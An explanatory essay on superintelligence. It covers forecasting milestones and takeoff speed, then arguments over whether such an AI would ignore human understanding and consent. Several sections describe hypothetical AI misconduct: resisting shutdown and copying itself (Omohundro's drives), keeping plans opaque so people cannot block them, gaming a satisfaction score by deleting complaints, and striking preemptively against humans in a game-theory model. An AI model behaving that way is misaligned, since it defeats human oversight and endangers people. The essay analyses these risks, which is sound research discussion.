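# Would superintelligent AI disregard human understanding, and how soon could it arrive?

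## What do superintelligence, takeoff and ignoring human understanding mean?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system. Researchers disagree about how one would treat people, and some argue that it would not need to make itself understood or respect what anyone wants. They also disagree about when it could arrive and how quickly AI would make the final advance to it. Both disputes rely on a few terms, and a fair amount of the apparent disagreement comes from people using the same term to mean different things.

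### Superintelligence and the milestones before it

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined an ultraintelligent machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument requires only skill at designing machines, so a machine that was brilliant at AI design but poor at other intellectual tasks would set off the same process. Forecasters now track skill at AI research separately from other abilities.

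The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also required breadth. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted wisdom and social skills among those fields as well as creative scientific work. It could run on a digital computer or on cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and they perform worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By this definition, a program that proves theorems better than every mathematician but does nothing else is not a superintelligence either.

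Neither definition comes with a test, and a forecaster cannot put a date on "much smarter" without one. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, tries to supply tests by dividing progress towards superintelligence into milestones, four of which matter here.

The lowest is the Automated Coder (AC). According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an AI company has reached this level when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. People may still decide what the code is for.

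Deciding that well takes what the forecasters call research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has this skill, but it doesn't need to be good at work outside AI research, such as contract law. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for SAR at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Suppose the company has twenty ideas for improving its next model and enough computing power to try three. A SAR picks the three at least as well as the best human would, runs them, and works out what to try next.

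Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. One system could match a leading tax lawyer, a radiologist who reads scans from home and a structural engineer. In the AI Futures Project's test, the system gets the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, and must then be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do them all at once, since there may not be enough computers to run that many copies.

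Superintelligence goes beyond the experts, and here the forecasters put a number on "much better". They measure ability in standard deviations, a unit of how widely people spread around the middle of a group, and require that

$$s_{\text{super}} - s_{\text{best}} = 2\,(s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

where $s_{\text{median}}$ is the level of the median professional and $s_{\text{best}}$ that of the best human. If the best tax lawyer stands 4 standard deviations above the median one, a superintelligence stands 12 above. On a normal distribution about one person in 10³³ would reach that height, so nobody could check the figure against actual lawyers. The formula makes the definition exact without making it measurable. In practice "superintelligence" still means that the best lawyers would look ordinary beside it, and then some.

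This ladder omits "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, because the term's meaning varies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. Some require only the ability of a typical worker, while others require an economic upheaval on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

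The order of the four milestones follows largely from their definitions. A SAR must also qualify as an AC, and an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything will almost certainly match them at AI research. Most of the argument about speed is about how far apart the milestones are, which is an empirical question.

### Timelines and takeoff

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. One person may expect human-level AI next year and superintelligence forty years after that, while another may expect human-level AI in thirty years and superintelligence a month later.

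The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe now hold the first kind of view. She thinks they would have said ten years ago that AGI was a century away, but now accept that it could arrive within a decade and expect the world to change slowly afterwards. She adds that people with the shortest timelines often use "AGI" to mean something less capable, so the takeoff they appear to predict starts earlier and lasts longer.

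The traditional measure of takeoff speed is the number of years from human-level AI to superintelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. These bands are too wide for the current dispute over whether takeoff will last eleven months or six years, since both count as moderate. Cotra objects that both ends of the interval are "very slippery". Naming milestones helps, provided the reader checks which ones a forecast uses. A forecaster who counts from AC will report a longer takeoff than one who counts from TED-AI, even if they expect the same events on the same days.

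Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to define takeoff speed by economic growth instead. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, by the research group AI Impacts, looks for similar patterns in estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. It identifies only two apparent cases in which output doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier in four times as many. One fell between 4000 and 3000 BC, and the other, for which records are sparser, came around the beginning of agriculture. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the first such event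 in five thousand years.

His test has the advantage of not requiring a definition of intelligence. But *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that total output can stay flat while AI improves steadily. Suppose AI produces 1 of the economy's 100 units of output, and its output grows tenfold every year while the rest of the economy stays the same size. Total output then runs 100, 109, 199, 1,099. The economy doubles within a year without having doubled over the four years before, so the test counts this as a fast takeoff, even though AI's output grew at the same rate throughout.

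Cotra's own measure, from 2026, tracks progress in physical technologies such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. One year of progress is the average amount people have made per year over roughly the last twenty years. The measure is how many of these years of progress each calendar year would bring if AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields. For example, if battery makers gained in 2029 what used to take them a decade, the measure for batteries would be ten.

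Cotra sets out three views of what happens next, all starting from the same date for automated science:

- On the fast view, AI that improves AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or even days.
- On the slow view the same feedback exists, but it has to pass through factories, chips and robots, so the world becomes unrecognisable over a matter of years.
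- On the view she attributes to most sceptics, research goes modestly faster or merely avoids stagnation, and no takeoff happens.

Her measure shows how much these people disagree about the world, which a count of years to "superintelligence" can hide. But it would give poor warning, because on the fast view physical technology hardly changes during the months when the AI improves most.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the researcher Tom Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, how quickly AI abilities improve around the human level, from impact takeoff, how quickly the effects of AI grow. Years to superintelligence measure capabilities takeoff, while Christiano's doublings and Cotra's years of progress measure impact takeoff. The two speeds can differ greatly. Sarma and colleagues imagine a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who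 predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and note that both may be right. Factories in the United States adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the old lags may be a poor guide.

### How to read a forecast

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many dates instead of naming one. The median is the date that the milestone is equally likely to come before or after, in the forecaster's view. The 10th percentile is the date by which they give the milestone a 10% chance of having arrived, and the 90th percentile is the date by which they give it a 90% chance. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published these dates for the Automated Coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They have since moved their forecasts earlier, so the numbers are only examples here.

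| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Halstead gave the same estimate of how soon the milestone might come, but their estimates of how late it might come were twenty years apart, even though their medians differed by only fourteen months. All three forecasts stretch further after the median than before it, because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but could still take decades. Lifland's 10th percentile is two and a half years before the median, and the 90th is forty years after it.

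When a forecast has a long tail of later years, the most likely year usually comes before the median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and its readers often missed this difference. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

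Forecasters also give the probability that AI will reach a milestone by a certain date. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. The range covers several people who disagree about whether it will probably arrive by then, so their median arrival dates fall on both sides of the end of 2027.

Then there is the small print. The same group forecast that SAR would likely arrive in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Davidson's best guess, that the step from AGI to superintelligence takes less than a year, likewise holds only if humanity does not choose to go slower. These are conditional forecasts, and a reader who wants a plain probability has to put the condition back in:

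$$P(\text{by date}) = P(\text{no slowdown}) \times P(\text{by date} \mid \text{no slowdown}) + P(\text{slowdown}) \times P(\text{by date} \mid \text{slowdown})$$

Suppose a forecaster gives TED-AI a 50% chance before 2028 if nobody slows down, thinks a slowdown 30% likely, and believes that any slowdown would push the date past 2027. The plain probability is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. Forecasters do not always distinguish the conditional probability from the plain one. The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admitted that its forecasters had been unclear about which kind they were publishing, and that some of them had assumed the opposite of what their documentation implied. They settled on forecasts for a world where AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments halt development, a missed date will not show that such a forecast was wrong.

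### Three meanings of "ignoring human understanding"

The claim that a superintelligence would ignore human understanding can mean that people could not follow how it works (opacity), that it would not bother to explain itself (silence), or that it would give no weight to what people want (indifference). Writers easily shift from one meaning to another.

A doctor might read scans by an instinct she cannot put into words. She is opaque to her patients, who cannot follow how she reaches a diagnosis. But she is not silent, because she tells them everything she can, including what she found, how often she has been right before and what each treatment risks. She is not indifferent either, because she then does what the patient decides.

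Her colleague is an example of silence alone. He works from a one-page checklist that any patient could follow, but he never shows it to anyone. He has read the file and knows that this patient dreads drowsiness more than pain, so he picks the drug the patient would have picked. He then writes the prescription and leaves the room without explaining his choice.

A surgeon might explain an operation until the patient understands every step and refuses, then operate anyway. The surgeon disregards the patient's wishes without concealing anything, and may even be acting for the sake of the patient's health. Indifference to what people want does not require ill will, and it is compatible with concern for their welfare.

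Opacity depends on both the system and the observer, since a specialist with good instruments can often follow what baffles a patient. Silence and indifference concern what the system would choose to do. Bostrom defines superintelligence only by ability, including social skills, so a superintelligence in his sense would explain things better than the best human teacher and read people's wishes better than the most perceptive friend. If it stayed silent, that would be its choice, unless the listener couldn't understand the explanation.

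## Why might a superintelligence have no need of human understanding or consent?

The argument that a superintelligence would not bother to explain itself, and would not ask permission either, turns on what it would need and what it would want. Several writers developed the argument over nearly two decades, and it comes down to five premises:

1. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this the orthogonality thesis.
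2. Agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, building on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*.
3. A system can know exactly what people want without wanting it too.
4. A sufficiently capable system no longer depends on human labour, permission or cooperation.
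5. The system that people actually build will give little or no weight to what they understand or want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defend this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

If all five premises hold, the system will act on plans that nobody has understood or agreed to whenever those plans serve its goals better. Without the premise about its actual goals, the argument shows only that the system would not need people's understanding or consent.

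"Want" is shorthand here. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) note that such a machine need not be sentient, only very good at reaching its goals in many different environments.

### Different goals, similar means

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to achieve ends. That skill is as useful for counting the grains of sand on a beach as for curing a disease, so a system's intelligence does not determine its goal. He draws some support from the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs, even beliefs about what is good, do not motivate action without a desire. But the thesis can survive if Hume was wrong, because a strong enough desire could override any motivation a moral belief provides. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for very complicated goals, and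 a mind that urgently wanted to be unintelligent and could rewrite itself might not remain intelligent for long.

Many people find the thesis hard to accept because they associate intelligence with good character. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may be more moral than people, partly because criminality falls as IQ rises among humans. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that this pattern may come from human brains and societies, in which case we can infer little from it about machines.

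MIRI gives a simpler case in a reply to the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, a sceptic about AI risk. Suppose an agent must choose between writing poetry and building a paperclip factory, and it scores each plan by the number of paperclips it expects. It will build the factory. Someone may have a brilliant argument for poetry, but the argument doesn't change the number of paperclips. (Whether moral reasoning could change the way an agent keeps score is a further dispute.)

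Omohundro's standard example of instrumental convergence is a robot that plays chess. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argued that a powerful enough chess robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources, even if nobody had given it a survival instinct. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he allows that a design could remove them.

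Bostrom's list of convergent means also includes better technology, better thinking and keeping one's present goals. He argues that even a modest goal can lead an agent to seek resources without limit. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make and count them, then keep using resources to check the count as long as it had no better use for those resources.

People who understand an AI system's plan are better able to object to it or shut the system down. If the system's goals conflict with what people want, it therefore has a reason to keep its plans obscure, besides saving the effort of explaining them.

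*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space it searches. The program compares board positions, and pulling out a plug is not a legal move, so its search doesn't include ways to prevent that. This is right about chess programs, and it shows that Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that choose among actions in the wider world and can predict what will happen to them.

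A superintelligence could certainly do that, but its goals wouldn't necessarily reach that far, since people might build one for limited tasks. MIRI accepts this, but expects commercial pressure to favour systems with broader goals, and adds that "maximization is easier to specify than laziness".

### Knowing and caring

People often object that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would surely know what its makers meant. Defenders of the argument agree that it would know, but they deny that the knowledge would help.

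Suppose a company builds a system to raise its customer satisfaction score. As the system improves, it learns that the company wants happy customers and chose the score as a rough measure of that. It also learns that it can raise the score faster by deleting complaints. Learning what the company wants helps the system predict when someone will notice the deletions, but it doesn't change the system's goal from a high score to happy customers.

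Telling a superintelligent system to do what people mean works only if the system already has the goal of doing what people mean. Its builders have to give it that goal while it is still too limited to tell them how. How far training can overcome this difficulty is an empirical question.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *If We Succeed* (2022) that AI researchers should build machines that are uncertain what the true objective is, instead of giving them a fixed objective, as researchers usually do. Such a machine would have a reason to defer to people even if it could do all its own work, because people have information about its objective that it lacks.

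That reason might weaken as the machine learned. A superintelligence that could correctly predict every answer could stop asking and still give people what they wanted, but it would not have their consent.

### When would AI stop depending on people?

Today's AI systems depend on people for almost everything physical. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks what AI systems would need to keep running and multiplying if every human died. If the systems still used present hardware, robots would have to maintain the power supply, mine very pure quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up buildings to hold them. Later the systems would have to invent new technology as old materials ran short.

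Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not stop needing humans within ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she debates the question with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%. Lee has reported on delivery robots that seemed about to become widespread six years ago but still haven't. He doubts that robots will soon match the human hand, or the human body's ability to work for decades and heal its own cuts. He points out that chip factories depend on knowledge nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra expects AI to pick up that knowledge through training or by trial and error. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them.

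Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find people a hindrance. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, in the online supplement to their book, they write that "happy, healthy, free people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem". They cite chess, where a person working with an AI plays worse than the AI alone, and medicine, where doctors who use AI often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI does alone. Cotra, in a later Planned Obsolescence post, uses the word "supremacy" for the point at which removing people from a whole sector would raise its output. Chess and diagnosis are narrow tasks, so they are weak evidence about whether people would hinder an AI in mining or building power stations.

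Even an AI system that isn't fully self-sufficient can need people's labour without needing them to understand or agree to anything. Fruit growers need bees and have a reason to keep them healthy, but don't explain anything to them. Lee himself thinks that an AI could in theory run a whole society through workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do as it tells them, a decade or more before robots could replace those workers. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it. MIRI points out that a system with an internet connection could trade shares, rent computers and hire freelancers, who need not know what their jobs are for. Cotra also finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world while they still needed people for important physical work.

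AI could still need human labour for decades without requiring anyone's permission, because people have a veto only if they can withhold something the system needs and know when to withhold it.

### An example with two plans

Suppose a system scores plans by how well they serve its goals. One plan scores 100, but nobody can follow it. Another scores 90, and people can follow every step. Let $u$ be the value that the system places on people understanding what it does. It picks the opaque plan when

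$$100 > 90 + u$$

which means when $u$ is below 10. A system with no interest in human understanding has a $u$ of zero and picks the opaque plan, without any hostility towards people.

A superintelligence that doesn't need human understanding or consent might still seek them. A chess grandmaster can beat a beginner without saying a word, but some grandmasters explain their moves because they want the beginner to learn.

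Greater ability changes both scores and could widen or narrow the gap between them. A more capable system might discover plans far better than any a person could follow, or it might become so good at explaining that an explanation takes almost no effort.

| Case | Opaque plan | Explainable plan | The system explains if $u$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Ability widens the gap | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
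| Ability makes explaining cheap | 1,000 | 999 | 1 |

A system with a $u$ of 20 explains itself at the starting point. It stops if greater ability widens the gap to 800, but continues if the gap narrows to 1. So neither greater ability nor placing some value on human understanding is enough to determine the outcome. A system with a strict rule against plans people couldn't follow would choose the explainable plan in all three cases, even when that plan scored 800 points lower.

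So far the people in the example have no power. Now suppose that they always allow the explainable plan but block the opaque one with probability $b$, and that a blocked plan scores nothing. On average the opaque plan is then worth $100(1-b)$. Even a system that cares nothing for human understanding will choose the explainable plan as long as

$$100(1-b) < 90$$

or, in other words, as long as people have more than a 10% chance of blocking the opaque one. If their chance falls to 5%, the same system stops explaining itself, although its goals haven't changed. The independence premise amounts to the claim that $b$ will fall close to zero. Bostrom warns against relying on good behaviour of this kind. An agent that cooperates only because cooperation pays will stop as soon as it expects to do better without people.

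### Ants and gorillas

Many people know this argument through a comparison with animals. CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015) quotes Hawking as saying that the real risk was competence, not malice. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may have nothing against ants, but if the area to be flooded contains an anthill, "too bad for the ants".

Russell compares people facing superintelligence to gorillas. Campanella (2024) recounts in *Which AI Risks Matter?* that the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the human line by chance about ten million years ago. The gorillas' future now depends largely on what humans do, and Russell asks why people should expect to fare better beside machines more intelligent than themselves.

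Hawking's ant analogy shows that a conflict of aims and a large difference in power can cause serious harm without ill will. The gorilla analogy shows that one species can lose control of its future to another without anyone planning it. Neither analogy shows what goals a superintelligent machine would have. Some people clear the forests where gorillas live while others pay to protect them, because their goals differ, not their intelligence.

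If intelligence and goals can vary independently, high intelligence is no more a sign of indifference than of kindness. The popular version of the argument often leaves this out. Cook (2026), in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, assumes that a vastly superior intelligence will probably care no more about people than people do about ants or spiders.

The comparisons are also vague about how intelligence leads to power. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, complains that the gorilla comparison depicts helplessness without identifying the abilities that would make people helpless. Animals have sometimes done well against cleverer opponents, and Cegłowski gives the example of the emus that outmanoeuvred the Australian military in the 1930s. MIRI replies that repeated encounters favour the side that can learn and adapt, and points to mosquitoes. Scientists can now give male mosquitoes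 a gene that makes them father only sons, who inherit the gene, until there are too few females to sustain the population.

The largest difference is that gorillas and ants did not design or train humans. AI developers can influence what a system comes to want, because they choose what it learns from and what behaviour to reward. They can also test the result and decide not to release it. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that OpenAI decided in autumn 2026 not to release the model it had planned to call GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive. But developers' influence helps only if they use it well, and Russell expects the danger to come from people giving machines badly specified objectives.

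People, unlike ants, can also follow explanations, so a superintelligence could explain at least some of its plans to them. The same ability makes people easier to manipulate. MIRI notes that a person is easier to persuade, hire or blackmail than a cat.

### How many possible goals include people?

The orthogonality thesis shows only that an indifferent superintelligence is possible. It equally allows for one that is devoted to human welfare and never acts without consent. Bostrom accepts that people might deliberately build such a system, but he thinks it would probably be easier to build one that cares only about calculating the digits of pi.

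Defenders reply that hardly any possible goals include human welfare. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that very few of the things an AI could do with the world would involve building a flourishing human civilisation. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they add that most possible minds would not value a variety of other minds and civilisations either.

That would be decisive if developers picked goals at random, but they don't. There are about 10¹⁴³ ways to arrange a hundred letters and spaces, and almost none of them make sense in English, yet someone who sets out to write an English sentence usually manages it. Let $s$ be the probability that developers succeed in giving a system a goal that properly includes human welfare, and let $h$ be the chance that it ends up with such a goal even if they fail. Then

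$$P(\text{includes human welfare}) = s + (1-s)\,h$$

If $h$ is one in a million, the answer is almost exactly $s$, whether $s$ is 5% or 90%. The tiny share of suitable goals makes failure look very bad, but it doesn't show how likely failure is. That share may also be the wrong value for $h$, because a failed attempt at a goal might land close to the target, just as a failed attempt at a sentence is usually a sentence with mistakes in it.

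Muehlhauser and Helm doubt that giving a machine almost the right goal would be good enough. They conclude that a machine with the goal of minimising human suffering would seemingly find a way to kill everyone painlessly. If its goal were to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it might rewire people's brains so that they wanted only to lie quietly on the ground. Both goals are about people, but neither requires their consent. However, these examples assume that the machine takes a precisely stated goal to the extreme, and it is unclear how well that describes a system whose behaviour comes from training.

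Yudkowsky and Soares still have to show that $s$ is low. *The Problem* (2025), which they wrote with several MIRI colleagues, says a superintelligence is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals". The Argument's review of their book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, agrees that an AI more capable than any human would be "game over" if it had long-term goals and no specific preference for human wellbeing. But this only describes what would happen if an AI had the wrong goals. The book's reviewer in Lawfare thinks it is an open question how hard it is to give AI the right goals, and doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares can settle it.

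## Could trade, moral reasoning or slight concern protect human preferences?

A superintelligence might treat people decently even if its developers fail to give it a goal that properly includes human welfare. It might find people worth trading with, reason its way to ethics, or have some slight concern for them that nobody planned. It might also lack the relentless ambition that would bring it into conflict with them. Some of these possibilities would keep people alive but give them little say in anything.

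### Trade and its limits

People often trade with others who are worse than them at everything. Economists explain this by comparative advantage, the idea that a job is best left to whoever gives up the least by doing it, even if someone else would do it better. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings. An accountant takes twice as long but charges $300, so she hires the accountant.

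The same can hold between a person and an AI. Suppose an AI is short of computer time. In an hour it can either do research worth $1,000 or steer robots that service ten server racks, so each rack costs it $100 of research. A person takes an hour to service one rack and could otherwise earn $10 in that hour. If the AI pays the person $40 a rack, it saves $60 and the person gains $30. Over a working year of 2,000 hours, the AI gains $120,000.

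Now suppose the person lives on food grown on half an acre. If the AI covered that land with solar panels, the panels would power computers that earned the AI $300,000 a year.

| What the AI does | What it gains in a year |
|---|---|
| Pays the person $40 a rack | $120,000 |
| Gets the same work for nothing | $200,000 |
| Takes the land and loses the worker | $300,000 |

Both sides gain from the trade, but the AI gains more by taking the land. The person can't change this by accepting a lower wage, because even free labour is worth less to the AI than the land.

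Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, points out that the textbook arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes both sides will go on existing. It shows that two countries can each save hours of work by swapping hot dogs for buns, but not that either would gain more from the swap than from seizing the other's fields. Europeans could profit from trade with Native Americans, but the land was often worth more to them than the trade. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the cost of feeding them.

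Secure property rights help people who own land. If the AI can't take the half acre, it has to rent it, and the owner can charge up to $300,000 a year or keep growing food there. Someone with only labour to sell could still starve, even if everyone honours every contract. The AI will never pay them more than $200,000 a year, and if all farmland is equally valuable to it, the land needed to feed them rents for $300,000.

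Whether trade would protect people depends largely on what the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein note that people need energy to live but don't need advanced computer chips. An AI that was short of chips might hire people and pay them in food or medicine. One that was short of energy would have a reason to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would end the energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But it would presumably build chip factories too, and the next resource to run short might be one that people need.

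### Legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, want to make peaceful trade the better choice by giving AI systems some legal rights. Under present law an AI is its developer's property. If it turns out to have the wrong goals, the company will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the courts and police will support the company. An AI that expects this has a reason to strike first, and people who expect the AI to strike have a reason to get in before it. Their model gives the following payoffs:

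| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

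A legal right not to be switched off probably wouldn't prevent conflict between people and AI. Honouring that right would be a burden on people, and the AI would expect them to withdraw it eventually. A contract not to fight would also fail, because there might be no court left to enforce it after a breach. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computer time, and a court could make the buyer provide it.

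In the model, each side earns 3 from each of these small deals. After 1,667 deals, a side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack. Peace is then the best outcome for both, though each side still has to trust that the other won't attack.

This result needs a very patient AI. If each deal is worth only a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, endless trade beats a surprise attack only when

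$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} > 5000, \quad\text{so}\quad \delta > 0.9994$$

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that it would generally just mean more deals. With these payoffs, that is true only if the discounting is very slight. If, at each deal, the AI saw more than a 0.06% chance that trade was about to end permanently, it would do better to attack immediately.

The model also treats victory as a single payment, but the land in the earlier example pays $300,000 every year. If the AI can earn more from people's resources than from trading with them, patience makes an attack more attractive, and only the losses and risk of fighting will hold it back.

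Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could win a war against humans with almost no losses. "We are dead either way", they write. But they don't think every superintelligence could win so easily, because a war might destroy the things the AI wanted. People could make war riskier for the AI, for example with an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips.

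Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less conflict between the two groups today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these are people of similar ability who have to go on living near each other, whereas a superintelligence might not have to live near anyone.

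Rights could also make the problem worse by letting an AI earn enough money to become so powerful that it no longer needs peace with humans. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid it to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve itself without human oversight. They argue that an AI with property can at least be deterred by the threat of losing it, while one that expects to be deleted anyway has no reason to obey.

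### Could an AI reason its way to ethics?

Trade doesn't require the AI to care about anyone. The philosopher Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that a superintelligence might come to care about others simply by working out what its own goals are.

He starts with how hard it is to write down even a silly goal. Suppose a company tells its AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI would need to know whether staples count, and whether a paperclip still counts if it is 20 nanometres long or snaps at a touch. If a paperclip has to be usable, the AI would need to leave some paper and some people to clip it. Nobody could settle all these questions in advance, so the AI must learn what its goal is.

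It is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal, because learning requires a standard for getting things right, and that standard would then seem to be the real final goal. Petersen answers that the AI learns by seeking coherence, adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together and treating none of them as beyond revision. People do something similar when they work out what they really want from life.

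Petersen then extends the AI's concern to other people in four steps:

1. The AI has to take its future selves into account, because its plans will fail if a later self abandons them.
2. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between a later self and a separate successor with the same goal.
3. The AI is itself a successor of the people who designed it, so what they wanted helps to settle what its goal is.
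4. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's goals either, so the AI ends up looking for the goal that best fits with everyone's.

Petersen thinks this last activity is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. He also admits that his argument wouldn't work for a goal simple enough to write down, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact alloy, shape and size.

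Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can reply that an agent can be coherent and still have terrible goals. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to cause as much suffering as possible. Petersen knows the example and doesn't rely on coherence alone, so he also needs the steps about successors and designers. The last step looks weakest, because a lawyer settling an estate studies what the dead man wanted so that she can carry it out, but this doesn't commit her to giving any weight to his neighbours' wishes.

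Petersen's premise that an AI must learn its goals fits modern systems fairly well, since developers train them instead of writing out their goals. But training changes a system from outside, and the system may end up with goals it never reasoned about.

Even if Petersen is right and the AI does reason its way to ethics, people might not like its conclusions. People often justify putting themselves ahead of animals by pointing to their richer thoughts, their art or their greater capacity for happiness. An AI that applied the same principle more widely could imagine beings who surpass humans in all these ways, and might be able to create them. It might then decide that the land and energy people use would do more good supporting those beings.

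The AI could instead hold that all beings above some level of intelligence count equally. That might lead it to fill the world with as many beings as possible just above that level, and existing people would be in the way. Tests on familiar cases might not reveal this view, because an AI that held it would still sincerely choose to save a child over a dog.

### How little concern would be enough?

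A superintelligence might spare people without being especially ethical, if doing so took few enough resources. Paul Christiano argues that a very small amount of concern could suffice. People care a little about what weaker creatures want, and he thinks humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. Humans are our only example of minds this intelligent. Christiano therefore finds it strange to be confident that AI would care a million times less, especially when developers train it to imitate people and to treat them well.

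He adds that a mind with many separate preferences has many chances for one of them to be kind. Kindness that takes almost no resources would also face almost no pressure to disappear. Others doubt this, because even a tiny concern might eventually vanish if AI systems design their own successors for many generations and those that devote no resources to people do slightly better.

Yudkowsky works out what it would cost to spare the Earth's sunlight. Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and has to leave a gap so that light can reach the Earth. The Earth has a radius $R$ of about 6,400 km and is about 150 million km from the Sun, a distance $d$. The share of sunlight that the AI gives up is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at that distance:

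$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

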